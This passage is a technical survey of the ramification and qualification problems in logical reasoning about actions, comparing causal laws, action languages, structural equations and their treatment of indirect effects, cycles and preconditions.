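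The test also handles the two harder circuits. The staircase lamp's constraint does not show which fluent is the lamp, but the laws (up1 ≡ up2) ⇒ light and ¬(up1 ≡ up2) ⇒ ¬light make the lamp the effect. In Thielscher's relay circuit, the third switch is closed, and the laws derive that the relay is activated and that the second switch opens as a result. They do not derive a change in the first switch, so the test rejects the outcome in which that switch changes.

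An author who does not know the causal direction of a constraint φ can write the law True ⇒ φ. Its condition always holds, so φ is available as a premise in every derivation, which restores minimal change for that constraint. In the ventilated room, where the air might push a light plant off its duct, this law correctly allows either outcome, a stuffy room or a displaced plant. An author can therefore write different laws for the wiring and the ducts, even though their constraints have the same form.

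McCain and Turner compare their test with an earlier proposal by Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg, who also used inference rules but still selected outcomes by minimal change. Suppose an action puts water or wine on the table. Neither is there yet, and the house has no wine. Under a causal law, having no wine causes wine not to be on the table. The causal test accepts only the outcome with water. Brewka and Hertzberg's method also accepts an outcome in which wine is on the table and the house has acquired some, although putting a drink on the table does not cause the house to acquire wine.

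However, the test handles "or" poorly. If the house has both drinks, the test accepts water alone and wine alone but never both. When both change, the only relevant premise is "water or wine", which entails neither. Reiter's example of a coin on a chessboard raises the same difficulty, since the coin can touch a white and a black square at once.

### A predicate for being caused

Fangzhen Lin also published a causal solution in 1995, *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, but it represents causation as a predicate in the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something unspecified causes fluent p to have truth value v in situation s. The cause can be an action, as when loading a gun causes it to be loaded, or another fluent, as when a switch being up causes a lamp to be on. The first kind of statement suits direct effects and the second suits indirect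 ones.

Lin's best-known example is a suitcase with two latches, which springs open when both latches are up. Its causal law is

Holds(up1, s) ∧ Holds(up2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

The direct effects of flipping the first latch are

¬Holds(up1, s) → Caused(up1, true, do(flip1, s))

Holds(up1, s) → Caused(up1, false, do(flip1, s))

and the second latch has a matching pair. Lin (2011), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, sets out the rest of the method. The program first circumscribes Caused while holding all other predicates fixed. Because each law has the form "if this, then Caused", the circumscription only has to turn "if" into "if and only if":

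Caused(open, true, s) ↔ Holds(up1, s) ∧ Holds(up2, s)

Two further axioms connect causes with facts:

Caused(p, true, s) → Holds(p, s)

Caused(p, false, s) → ¬Holds(p, s)

Finally, a fluent without a cause keeps its value. For every action a that is possible in s,

Holds(p, do(a, s)) ↔ Caused(p, true, do(a, s)) ∨ (Holds(p, s) ∧ ¬Caused(p, false, do(a, s)))

This has the same shape as Reiter's successor state axiom, with Caused in place of the lists γ⁺ and γ⁻.

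Suppose the first latch is down, the second is up and the suitcase is closed. Flipping the first latch causes it to be up. No law gives a cause for the second latch to move, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to be open. Minimal change also allowed an outcome in which the second latch drops and the suitcase stays closed. That outcome would require Caused(up2, false, do(flip1, s)), which is false after the circumscription.

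The order of these steps matters because circumscribing all the axioms together while letting Holds vary would bring back the exchange from the Yale shooting problem. A model could then contain a cause for the second latch to drop in place of a cause for the lid to open.

Lin's law is stronger than McCain and Turner's inference rule in one respect, because together with the axiom that whatever is caused to be true is true, it entails the ordinary constraint that a suitcase with both latches up is open. A program can therefore use the law to infer from a closed lid and a raised first latch that the second latch is down. The law does not cover closing. If someone pushes a latch down again, the suitcase stays open, which is correct for a suitcase but would be wrong for a lamp.

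These laws do not mention actions, so a law written once applies to every action, including ones added later. Lin gives the example of a large C program, in which it is hard to list how changing one pointer's value affects all the others. The list nevertheless follows from the simple principle that pointers to the same location must have the same value. Another of his laws states that if a package is in a truck and the truck is at a location, then the package is caused to be at that location. Applied to a spoon in a teacup, the same law gives the spoon's new location when the cup moves, which the "sleeping dog" strategy failed to do.

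### Giving every fact a cause

McCain and Turner's 1995 test treats inertia as a special source of premises. Their later system, from *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (1997), has only causal laws, including inertia. A causal theory is a set of laws of the form F ⇒ G, read as "necessarily, if F is true, then G is caused".

Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues, in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, give the definition. Let T be a causal theory and I an interpretation, which assigns a value to everything the theory mentions. The reduct of T is

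Tᴵ = { G : T contains a law F ⇒ G whose condition F is true in I }

An interpretation I is "causally explained" if it is the only interpretation that satisfies every formula in Tᴵ. This requirement reflects the idea that every fact has a cause. An interpretation fails if it violates something that has a cause or if the causes leave some value open.

In these theories, a law's condition has to be true in I, but the program does not have to derive it first. The law p ⇒ p, which would be useless as an inference rule, therefore makes p true by default. In a theory with no other law, an interpretation in which p is true has the reduct {p} and passes. An interpretation in which p is false fails because its reduct is empty, and both values of p satisfy an empty reduct.

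Inertia takes advantage of this. Write sw2(0) and sw2(1) for the second switch's being closed before and after the action:

sw2(0) ∧ sw2(1) ⇒ sw2(1)

¬sw2(0) ∧ ¬sw2(1) ⇒ ¬sw2(1)

Under these laws, if the switch was closed and still is, its earlier position is a cause of its present one, but the laws provide no cause for a change. The values before the action and the choice of action come from outside the model, so each of these facts p gets the laws p ⇒ p and ¬p ⇒ ¬p, which provide a cause for p if it is true and for ¬p if p is false.

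In the circuit, both candidate outcomes start from the same facts, and in both the toggle causes sw1(1). If the lamp comes on, inertia causes sw2(1) and the wiring law causes light(1), so the reduct fixes all three values. If the second switch opens instead, the second wiring law causes ¬light(1). But neither inertia law applies to the second switch, because it has changed, so the reduct does not fix the value of sw2(1). The outcome fails because a second interpretation also satisfies the reduct.

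For many theories a program can carry out this test in ordinary logic. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, translated a subclass of causal theories into propositional formulas. When every law has a single literal as its consequent, the translation, known as completion, collects the conditions of all the laws for each literal and makes them both necessary and sufficient. For the second switch's being open after the action it gives

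¬sw2(1) ↔ (¬sw2(0) ∧ ¬sw2(1)) ∨ (toggle2 ∧ sw2(0))

If the switch was closed before, this reduces to an explanation closure axiom, under which the switch is open afterwards only if someone toggled it. The completion for the lamp is just the wiring constraint, light(1) ↔ sw1(1) ∧ sw2(1). These formulas are all reversible, yet the switch no longer opens by itself. They preserve the direction of the causal laws because each literal has its own list of causes, and the lamp is not on the list for the switches.

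Causal theories can also represent actions with uncertain results. For a coin toss the author writes

toss ∧ heads(1) ⇒ heads(1)

toss ∧ ¬heads(1) ⇒ ¬heads(1)

The toss then provides a cause for whichever side lands up, so the laws allow both outcomes. The same pair of laws for each colour of the chessboard, with a law that the coin must touch at least one colour, allows it to touch white, black or both. Uncertain effects still cause problems when they lead to indirect effects. Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, find that the main methods based on causal relations between fluents all fail on such combinations. They propose a weaker relation that ties causation to actions, in which a literal may, but need not, change when someone performs a given action.

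### Action languages

Action languages express these ideas in a notation closer to English, without time stamps. A description in such a language defines a graph, in which the nodes are states and the arrows are the transitions that actions can bring about. An early language, 𝒜, had inertia but no laws for indirect effects. Its successors have them. In the language ℬ, which Gelfond and Lifschitz described in 1998, in 𝒞, which Giunchiglia and Lifschitz introduced the same year, and in 𝒞+, the extension by Giunchiglia and colleagues, the law that turns on the lamp looks like this:

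| Language | Law for the lamp | Inertia |
|---|---|---|
| ℬ | light **if** sw1, sw2 | built in for every fluent |
| 𝒞 | **caused** light **if** sw1 ∧ sw2 | the author declares it |
| 𝒞+ | **caused** Lamp = on **if** Switch1 = closed ∧ Switch2 = closed | the author declares it |

ℬ uses the fixpoint test of 1995, while 𝒞 and 𝒞+ use the requirement of a unique interpretation. In 𝒞, a law about change has the form

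**caused** F **if** G **after** H

where F and G concern the new state, and H concerns the old state and the action. The direct effect "toggle1 **causes** sw1 **if** ¬sw1" abbreviates a law of this form, and so does "**inertial** F", which stands for "**caused** F **if** F **after** F".

Because inertia is a declaration, the author can withhold it. Take a door with a spring that closes it whenever nobody holds it open. In 𝒞, the author declares inertia for "held" but not for "closed", and writes

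**caused** closed **if** closed

**caused** ¬closed **if** held

When someone lets go, no law provides a cause for the door to be open. The only explained outcome is that the door is closed, so it shuts even though no action shut it. In ℬ, the law "closed **if** closed" adds nothing, because it only derives what the program has already derived, and the door would stay open by inertia. Such a law is a small cycle, and *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* observes that causal approaches generally agree on laws without cycles and differ on those with them.

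𝒞+ adds fluents that can take more than two values. In 𝒞, a box's location needs a true-or-false fluent for each place, and laws under which being in one place causes the box not to be in any other. With ten places, that takes 90 laws for each box. In 𝒞+, Loc(b) is a single fluent whose value is a place. A fluent can have only one value at a time, so these laws are unnecessary.

The language also lets an author describe an action by its attributes. To say that robot r moves box b to place l, the author writes Move(b), Mover(b) = r and Destination(b) = l instead of Move(r, b, l). The author can later add an attribute, such as which robot does the moving, without rewriting the laws that mention the move.

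In an example with two boxes and three places that each hold one box, there are six states, and one action can lead from any state to any other. The boxes can swap places because two moves can happen at once. Giunchiglia and colleagues proved that a program can always replace a fluent that has finitely many values with true-or-false fluents. For finite domains, then, 𝒞+ makes models shorter but does not allow new predictions. They also translated a version of Pednault's ADL into 𝒞+ without using any laws that relate fluents within a single state, which are the laws that produce indirect effects.

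### Structural equations

Judea Pearl's structural causal models, which statisticians and social scientists also use, give formulas a direction in a different way. Each variable has one equation that determines its value from other variables. The equation for the lamp is

light := sw1 ∧ sw2

where := means that the right side determines the left. An intervention replaces the equation of one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Closing the first switch sets sw1 to true. The lamp's equation still applies, so the lamp comes on. The second switch keeps its value because its own equation does not depend on the lamp. As in the completion of a causal theory, every variable has its own formula, and this prevents the program from changing a cause in order to preserve an effect.

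Several works translate between structural causal models and logic-based ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) uses the Bochman transformation, which turns a structural causal model into a system of causal rules. It proves that every world these rules explain is a solution of the original equations. The translation also covers models in which variables influence each other in a circle, which Pearl excludes. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) translates in the opposite direction. It maps theories in David Poole's independent choice logic, a formalism for reasoning under uncertainty, to probabilistic causal models. This mapping gives the logic Halpern and Pearl's definitions of what actually caused an event and what explains it, and gives the structural approach explicit actions and general laws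 about many objects.

Unlike Pearl's interventions, however, actions in these languages cannot override a mechanism, because the causal laws hold in every state. Suppose both switches are closed, and the model describes an action whose direct effect is that the lamp is off. For Pearl, this intervention deletes the lamp's equation, so the lamp is dark while both switches stay closed. Under McCain and Turner's test, the action is impossible. No next state passes, because the law derives a lit lamp from the closed switches and nothing derives that either switch opens. To represent unscrewing the bulb, a modeler has to add a fluent for the bulb and make it a condition of the law.

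Structural equations also don't assume inertia by default. To make the second switch keep its position, the modeller has to index the variables by time and write an equation such as sw2(1) := sw2(0), with an exception for toggling. That equation is in effect a successor state axiom.

### What "caused" means

Causal laws raise the question of what makes them true. In an online debate recorded under the title of his paper, *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, Peter Grünwald (1998) complained that nobody had specified what must happen in the world for Lin's predicate Caused(p, v, s) to hold. The predicate gets its meaning only from the axioms it appears in. Grünwald preferred a predicate modelled on Pearl's interventions, Do(X, B), which means that an intervention sets X to the value B. He thought that someone with a complete description of a moment could usually tell whether such an intervention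 was taking place.

Grünwald used the suitcase example to show an ambiguity about what causes the suitcase to open. Lin's law implies that both latches being up causes it to be open. He asked whether we should instead say that putting the latches up causes it to open.

Lifschitz defended Lin with an example from the philosopher John Searle. A table presses on the rug beneath it because of gravity, and gravity is not an event. Some causes are standing conditions, so a theory limited to interventions leaves them out. Grünwald agreed that his concept was too narrow in general but thought it was enough for most of the examples then under discussion. He also acknowledged that the definitions of Do and Caused are very similar and might even be equivalent, though nobody had proved it.

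McCain and Turner had already offered a partial answer by giving causal laws truth conditions. Their 1995 paper introduces partial states, which assign truth values to some fluents and leave others open. The law φ ⇒ ψ is true if every partial state that makes φ true also makes ψ true. In the circuit, every partial state with both switches closed also has the lamp lit. But there may be a partial state in which the first switch is closed, the lamp is dark and the position of the second switch is left open. The law from closed switches to lit lamp is then true, while the reversed law from dark lamp to open switch is false. This definition explains why a causal law doesn't imply its contrapositive. A modeller can't use it to find out which laws are true of a real circuit, because the laws themselves determine which partial states the model contains.

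McCain and Turner also intend their causal rules to express only that one state of affairs determines another, and they regard causation as just one kind of determination. An example from Grünwald supports this broader reading. If someone has put a light on, we can conclude that someone has put its switch on. Both Do and Caused can express this as a rule from the light to the switch, although hardly anyone would say that putting on the light causes the switch to move.

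Another participant, Erik Sandewall, doubted that Lin's predicate was new. His group already used a predicate, Occlude, which exempts a fluent from inertia much as Releases does in the event calculus. Lin agreed that the two methods of minimisation were very similar. But occluding a fluent only permits it to change, whereas Caused(p, true, s) entails that p is true, so a causal law entails the corresponding state constraint.

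Sandewall also suggested using separate formal devices for chains of events and for standing dependencies. The distinction can affect predictions. Suppose both latches of the suitcase are up and someone pushes the lid shut. Under Lin's law the raised latches still cause the suitcase to be open, so the action has contradictory effects and is impossible. Grünwald proposed a law that applies only when something causes one latch to be up while the other is up. Nothing is moving the latches here, so his law doesn't apply and the lid can stay closed. Lin's law fits a suitcase with a strong spring, and Grünwald's fits one whose lid will rest shut with the latches undone. Lin's formalism can express both laws, since it allows Caused in both the condition and the conclusion of a law. But when Caused appears in a condition, the program may no longer be able to minimise causes simply by turning "if"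 into "if and only if".

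## What happens when one effect sets off another?

McCain and Turner's fixpoint test compares the state before an action with a proposed state after it, so it doesn't account for anything that happens only in between. Thielscher instead starts with the direct effects and adds indirect effects one at a time. His method gives a different prediction when a momentary effect causes a lasting change.

### Adding one effect at a time

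Thielscher writes a causal relationship as

e causes r if C

where e and r are literals and C is a formula. If e has just come about and C is true, then r comes about too. C may have been true all along, but e has to be new.

The program keeps track of new effects with a pair (S, E), where S is the current version of the state and E is the set of effects so far. At the start, S includes the direct effects, and E contains only those. A relationship is applicable when e is in E, C is true in S and r is false in S. Applying it makes r true in S and adds r to E, replacing ¬r if E contained it. The program can apply any applicable relationship, then another, and so on. Every state it reaches that satisfies all the state constraints is a possible result of the action.

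The lamp circuit needs four relationships, where ⊤ is a condition that always holds:

sw1 causes light if sw2

sw2 causes light if sw1

¬sw1 causes ¬light if ⊤

¬sw2 causes ¬light if ⊤

Suppose the second switch is closed and the lamp is off. When someone closes the first switch, the program starts from ({sw1, sw2, ¬light}, {sw1}). Only the top relationship applies, and it yields ({sw1, sw2, light}, {sw1, light}), which satisfies the wiring constraint.

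The set E matters when two actions lead to the same preliminary state. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, S contains sw1 and sw2 whichever switch the person closed. E shows which one that was, and therefore which one should spring open.

A program can generate the relationships from the state constraints and the influence pairs, which list the fluents that can directly affect each other. It first rewrites the constraints as a conjunction of clauses. For the lamp these are

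(¬sw1 ∨ ¬sw2 ∨ light) ∧ (sw1 ∨ ¬light) ∧ (sw2 ∨ ¬light)

An action violates a clause when it makes the last true alternative false, and making any other alternative true repairs the clause. Each ordered pair of alternatives in a clause therefore gives one possible causal relationship, so the lamp has ten. The influence pairs (sw1, light) and (sw2, light) allow only the four above. They exclude the other six, including "sw1 causes ¬sw2 if ¬light", which would make the second switch spring open.

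If one switch belongs to ten sub-circuits, 40 relationships replace the 2,048 action laws that a complete description would otherwise need. Rewriting a constraint as clauses can make it exponentially longer, but Thielscher expects this to matter little in large domains, where each constraint usually involves only a few fluents.

### A flash that leaves a trace

Thielscher's test case adds a light detector to the relay circuit and rewires it so that closing the first switch can power both the lamp and the relay. The detector comes on as soon as the lamp does, and then stays on. The constraints are

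sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light

sw1 ∧ sw3 ≡ relay

relay → ¬sw2

light → detect

At the start, the first switch is open, the other two are closed, and the lamp, relay and detector are off. Someone closes the first switch. The relay must end up active, with the second switch open and the lamp dark. But the lamp may light for an instant before the relay opens the second switch, and the detector may register the flash. The program can reach a result with the detector on or one with it off.

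| Step | Without a flash | With a flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sw1 causes relay if sw3 | sw1 causes light if sw2 |
| 2 | relay causes ¬sw2 | light causes detect |
| 3 | | sw1 causes relay if sw3 |
| 4 | | relay causes ¬sw2 |
| 5 | | ¬sw2 causes ¬light |
| Detector at the end | off | on |

The fixpoint test allows only the result with the detector off. If the detector is on at the end, the final state shares only two facts with the initial state, that the third switch is closed and the lamp is dark. The causal laws, applied to these facts and the closed first switch, imply that the relay is active and the second switch is open. They don't imply that the detector is on, because the law for the detector requires the lamp to be lit. The test therefore predicts with certainty that the detector stays off, which Thielscher considers too optimistic. Any method that requires minimal change fails in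 the same way, because the result with the detector on includes every change in the other result plus one more.

Thielscher proved that applying his causal relationships produces every state that passes the fixpoint test, provided the consequence of each causal law is a literal or a conjunction of literals. The detector example shows that it can also produce states that fail the test. He concludes that a theory of indirect effects should exclude changes that have no cause, which is not always the same as minimising change.

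If a program can apply the same relationships in two different orders, both orders lead to the same state. Order can still affect the result, because an early step can remove the condition for another. For example, once the relay has opened the second switch, the lamp can't light and the detector has nothing to register.

### Effects with and without a delay

Because the program may apply the relationships in any order, it can also derive events that could never happen. In *Reasoning About Actions*, Thielscher gives the example of a bowl of soup on a table. Each side of the table is either on the ground or in the air, and if only one side is in the air, the soup spills and stains the tablecloth.

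Two people lift both sides of the table at once, so the direct effects are that neither side is on the ground. The program then derives that the left side is in the air. It hasn't yet done the same for the right side, so the table is tilted in the program's current state, and the relationship for the stain can be applied. If the program applies it before updating the right side, the final state has a level table and a stained cloth.

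To exclude this result, Thielscher distinguishes two kinds of state constraint. A steady constraint must hold at every instant. For example, a side of the table is never both on the ground and in the air. A stabilising constraint can fail briefly after an action, as when someone blocks the last duct in a room and the air takes a moment to become stuffy. The constraint that the cloth is stained if the table is tilted is also stabilising, because the soup needs time to spill. Under the revised definition, the program first applies relationships from steady constraints until all of those constraints hold. It can then apply one relationship from a stabilising constraint, after which it must restore the steady constraints. Both sides of the table are therefore in the air before the program checks for a stain, and Thielscher proves that the clean cloth is the only result.

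In the detector circuit all four constraints are stabilising, so both of its results remain possible. The revision distinguishes a delay from no delay but treats all delays as equal. A modeller who knows that this relay is much slower than the lamp cannot say so in the model, so the program will still allow the detector to stay off. Thielscher considered stating exact delays but objected that people often don't know them, and that a model with unspecified delays would also have to forbid other actions in the meantime.

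### Effects that may happen and effects that must

Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré (2002), in *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem*, object that Thielscher's relationships are optional. The program may stop as soon as the constraints hold, even if other relationships are still applicable. Their example is a counter that adds one each time the voltage on an output line changes from 0 to 1:

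out causes count(n+1) if count(n)

Any number on the counter is compatible with the present voltage, so no state constraint links the two. The program therefore doesn't have to apply the relationship, and a counter at 7 may stay at 7 after the voltage rises. The program may also apply the relationship repeatedly, because "out" stays in E. A single rise in voltage can then take the counter from 7 to 8, 9, 10 or any higher number.

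In their own language, a rule for an indirect effect has the form

initiating F causes r if G

This means that r must come about whenever F changes from false to true, provided that G was true before the action. The counter can then advance only once, because the rule uses the count from the starting state. For an uncertain effect, the modeller writes "possibly causes" instead of "causes". For a poor shot, the rule might be that shooting possibly causes the victim's death if the gun is loaded. Van Belleghem and colleagues proved that Thielscher's unconditional relationship "e causes r" is equivalent to their rule with "possibly".

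The trigger F can be a whole formula, which solves the soup example. If the trigger is that the two sides of the table are at different heights, lifting both sides never makes it true, so the soup doesn't spill and no separate class of steady constraints is needed. But the lamp no longer flashes either. If its trigger is that both switches are closed, the relay's effect on the second switch keeps the trigger from becoming true, so the detector stays off. Van Belleghem and colleagues would represent a real delay with an explicit rule for delayed effects.

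### Gears that start themselves

Two meshed gears always turn or stand still together. Their causal laws form cycles:

turn1 ⇒ turn2

turn2 ⇒ turn1

¬turn1 ⇒ ¬turn2

¬turn2 ⇒ ¬turn1

Suppose both gears are still and the only action is to wait. The 1995 fixpoint test correctly predicts that they stay still. A next state in which both gears turn fails the test because it shares no facts with the starting state and waiting has no direct effects, so there is nothing from which to derive that either gear turns. A state in which only one gear turns also fails, because the laws imply that if one gear is still, the other is too. The state in which both gears are still passes because inertia preserves both facts.

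The causal theories McCain and Turner introduced in 1997 give a different answer. Suppose both gears turn after the wait. The conditions of the first two laws are then true, so the reduct contains turn2 and turn1 and fixes both values. The interpretation counts as causally explained because each gear's motion causes the other's. The theory also accepts the interpretation in which the gears stay still, so it predicts that they might start turning without being touched. For the same reason, gears already turning might stop.

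The two answers differ because only the 1995 test requires a program to derive a law's condition before using the law. The action languages ℬ and 𝒞 inherited this difference. In *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles*, Strass and Thielscher cite a result by Gelfond and Lifschitz that part of ℬ translates faithfully into 𝒞 if its laws about single states contain no cycles.

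The gears also stay still under Thielscher's causal relationships. After a wait, E is empty, so nothing triggers the first relationship. If someone starts the first gear, E contains turn1, and the second gear turns as an indirect effect.

### Proofs that have to end

Van Belleghem and colleagues exclude self-support by treating their rules as an inductive definition of what an action causes. Under such a definition, a claim is true only if it has a finite proof that ends in facts already settled, such as which actions occurred and what was true beforehand. When someone starts the first gear, that gear turns because it was started, and the second turns because the first does. If someone only waits, any attempt to prove that the first gear turns fails, because it either ends in the false claim that someone started a gear or goes round the cycle forever.

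Some effects depend on the absence of others. Suppose an alarm sounds if the first gear starts while the second stays still. The program must check whether anything causes the second gear to turn before it can determine whether the alarm sounds. It therefore starts by marking every effect "unknown" and resolves them in rounds. If someone starts the first gear, the program finds in the first round that both gears turn, and in the second that the alarm stays silent.

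Effects that depend on each other's absence may remain unknown no matter how many rounds the program completes. Van Belleghem and colleagues treat this as an error in the rules and the resulting state as invalid, so the action is impossible. They do the same if the rules cause a fluent to be both true and false. Otherwise, rules without "possibly" determine exactly one next state.

### Loops in first-order logic

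Ordinary first-order logic can't express in general that a chain of causes of any length leads back to an action. Denecker and Eugenia Ternovska therefore extended the logic in 2007, adding inductive definitions to the situation calculus. Strass and Thielscher (2013) kept first-order logic and restricted the causal laws instead. Their laws have the form

effect e causes r if C₁ before C₂

where e changes from false to true, C₁ holds before the action and C₂ holds after it. They illustrate the need for two conditions with a version of the soup story in which the bowl slides off the tilted table. The law for lifting the left side is

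effect leftUp causes spill if onTable before ¬rightUp

The program has to check whether the bowl was on the table in the old state, because it may have fallen off by the new state. It has to check whether the right side is raised in the new state, because someone may have lifted that side at the same time.

In a simple translation into logic, a fluent is true after an action exactly when it was already true and stays true, the action makes it true directly, or a law makes it true indirectly. This allows the gears to start turning during a wait, because each gear's motion triggers the law that moves the other. Strass and Thielscher therefore identify the loops in the laws. The gears have two, one for starting and one for stopping. A loop is active only if the action directly brings about one of its members, or if a law triggered from outside the loop brings one about. They add an axiom that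 when a loop could change a fluent but is inactive, the fluent has a cause to keep its old value. Waiting activates neither loop, so the gears stay still.

The idea comes from logic programming, where Fangzhen Lin and Yuting Zhao had used "loop formulas" to exclude facts that support only each other. Strass and Thielscher proved that their axioms allow exactly the next states that can be constructed step by step from the direct effects. To keep the set of loops finite, they require every variable in a law's trigger to appear in its effect and restrict which terms can be arguments of fluents. The number of loops can still grow exponentially.

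### Indirect effects on a timeline

In *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* (1999), Shanahan showed that the event calculus needs only minor additions to handle the standard examples of indirect effects, including effects that interact and spread instantaneously. But his method can't handle cycles whose members justify each other. Strass and Thielscher note that he acknowledged this limitation. Jeremy Forth and Rob Miller later removed it with a more elaborate form of circumscription, which minimises predicates in nested groups with different priorities.

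In 1996, Joakim Gustafsson and Patrick Doherty proposed another method for a single timeline. They use occlusion, which exempts a named fluent from inertia while an action takes place. In the lamp circuit, a change in a switch occludes the lamp, and the wiring constraint then determines the lamp's new value. When someone closes the first switch, no rule occludes the second, so inertia keeps the second switch closed.

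Because occlusion only permits a change, an occluded fluent may take either value if the constraints don't settle it. Thielscher describes this problem in a related method that lets actions release fluents from inertia. In that method, a turkey can start walking because someone shoots at it with an unloaded gun. Cycles are also a problem for occlusion. If a change in either gear occludes the other, then in an interpretation where both gears start turning, each gear's change exempts the other from inertia. Gustafsson and Doherty's circumscription amounts to a first-order formula, and Strass and Thielscher conclude that it can't exclude such cycles on its own.

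### Disagreements about the world and about the logic

The table compares what five of these methods predict for the two test cases, assuming that the modeller adds no explicit delays.

| Method | Can the detector register a flash? | Can gears start while someone waits? | Source of multiple outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thielscher's relationships | yes | no | the choice and order of relationships |
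| 1995 fixpoint test | no | no | several states can pass |
| 1997 causal theories | no | yes | several interpretations can be explained |
| Van Belleghem and colleagues | no | no | rules with "possibly causes" |
| Strass and Thielscher | no | no | several final states can justify themselves |

Strass and Thielscher's method cannot predict the flash that Thielscher's earlier method could. They acknowledge this limitation for a similar circuit, in which a current flows just long enough to blow a fuse. Their laws refer only to the states before and after an action, and the current is absent from both.

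The disagreement over the detector is factual, and an engineer could settle it by measuring how long the lamp and relay take to respond. A modeller who knows the answer can add it to a method that looks only at the final state. In the language of Van Belleghem and colleagues, for instance, the modeller could write that closing the first switch possibly causes the detector to come on. The modeller then has to anticipate the flash, whereas Thielscher's program derives it from the separate connections between the parts. The counter also raises a factual question. Optional relationships suit a lamp that may or may not light before the relay acts, but they don't suit a counter, which has to register every pulse to work correctly.

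How a formalism treats uncertain effects depends partly on what it can express. Strass and Thielscher give the example of a person taking off a hat, which ends up either in the wardrobe or on the bed. They write one law that puts the hat in the wardrobe if it is not on the bed afterwards, and another that puts it on the bed if it is not in the wardrobe afterwards. Exactly two final states satisfy these laws, one for each place. Under an inductive definition, two rules that each depend on the absence of the other's effect leave both effects unknown. Replacing them with two "possibly causes" rules allows too many outcomes, because the hat could then be in both places or in neither.

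Nobody believes that gears start by themselves, so the methods disagree only about the logic, specifically whether a cause just has to be present or must also lead back to an action or an earlier fact. The weaker requirement is useful because it allows the law in 𝒞 that shuts the spring door by default, which supports itself just as the gears do.

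## When should a law forbid an action instead of adding an effect?

In 1980, McCarthy considered a rule for crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A modeller can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still think of another. In an earlier version, quoted by Ginsberg and Smith, the boat runs on diesel, and a passing hawk must not drop a cow turd onto its exhaust stack. McCarthy's best-known example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check for potatoes, and Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that checking would not make them certain, because someone could still block the pipe while the driver walks to the car's front door.

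No finite list of preconditions is complete, but some obstacles can be inferred from the model's state constraints. For example, if a constraint rules out an engine running with a blocked exhaust, a program may be able to infer that a potato in the tailpipe prevents the car from starting. A precondition that follows from a constraint is called implicit. Some researchers use "qualification problem" for the task of finding implicit preconditions, while *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (Kvarnström and Doherty, 2000) applies the term to a whole class of related problems. Thielscher reserves it for unlikely obstacles like the potato. A planner has to prove that an implicit precondition holds, but may assume that an unlikely obstacle is absent.

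### The emperor's decree

When an action would violate a state constraint, either something else changes so that the constraint still holds, or the action is impossible. In *State Constraints Revisited*, Lin and Reiter (1994) call a constraint a ramification constraint if it adds indirect effects, and a qualification constraint if it restricts when an action is possible. Ginsberg and Smith drew the same distinction in 1988.

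McCain and Turner illustrate it with a simplified version of one of Lin and Reiter's examples. In an ancient kingdom there are two blocks, and the emperor has decreed that at most one of them may be yellow at a time:

¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2)

The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first block yellow too. The decree should make this impossible. But a method based on minimal change finds a state that satisfies both the constraint and the direct effect. In that state, the first block is yellow and the second no longer is, so painting one block would remove the colour from the other.

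McCain and Turner can write a constraint φ as the causal law True ⇒ φ, which makes it a ramification constraint, or as ¬φ ⇒ False, which makes it a qualification constraint. Their fixpoint test accepts a next state only if inertia, the direct effects and the causal laws account for the value of every fluent in it. The first block has to be yellow afterwards, so there are two candidate next states.

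| Proposed next state | With True ⇒ ¬(yellow1 ∧ yellow2) | With yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ False |
|---|---|---|
| only the first block is yellow | passes, because the law and the new paint imply that the second block is not yellow | fails, because nothing accounts for the second block's change |
| both blocks are yellow | fails, because the law contradicts this state | fails, because the law derives a contradiction |

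The qualification constraint leaves no possible next state, so the action is impossible. McCain and Turner proved that adding a law of the form ¬φ ⇒ False removes the next states that violate φ and has no other effect.

The two laws differ because the semantics uses partial states, which leave some fluents open. The law True ⇒ φ means that φ is true in every partial state, so any partial state in which the first block is yellow must also settle that the second is not. The law ¬φ ⇒ False means only that no partial state makes φ false, so the first block can be yellow while the colour of the second remains open.

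A law with a causal direction can both add effects and forbid actions, so the modeller doesn't have to choose between them. The law that makes a turkey stop walking when it is shot dead also makes it impossible to get a dead turkey to walk. McCain and Turner's principle is that nobody can perform an action that implies a change without causing it. Brewka and Hertzberg's method can't derive preconditions of this kind, because it selects outcomes by minimal change.

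### Deciding which kind of constraint it is

The modeller can't tell from the constraint alone whether to forbid an action or add an effect. Suppose a robot tries to move a block to a place that another block occupies, and the constraint is that two things can't be in the same place. Ginsberg and Smith point out that the second block may stop the robot's arm, but a powerful arm may knock that block aside or squash it. Similarly, a potato in the tailpipe may keep a car from starting, but one in the exhaust nozzle of a space shuttle would surely not prevent the launch.

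*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for programs that update a store of facts according to general rules. Suppose a rule forbids anything from belonging to both of two categories, and an action moves an object from one to the other without deleting the fact that it belonged to the first. The program could either delete that fact or refuse the action. Both options satisfy the rule, so someone has to specify which one the program should use. The paper's own method detects that the new state is inconsistent but does not repair it.

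McIlraith sorts the constraints by hand and offers a rule of thumb rather than a provably correct method. Causal statements and definitions become ramification constraints. In her power plant example, one such constraint says that water enters the header if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply work normally. Statements of physical impossibility become qualification constraints, such as that the pump is never on while someone fills the header by hand. People tend to write causal statements as implications and impossibilities as negated conjunctions, which helps a program tell them apart, but this depends on their habits because ¬(A ∧ B) is logically equivalent to A → ¬B.

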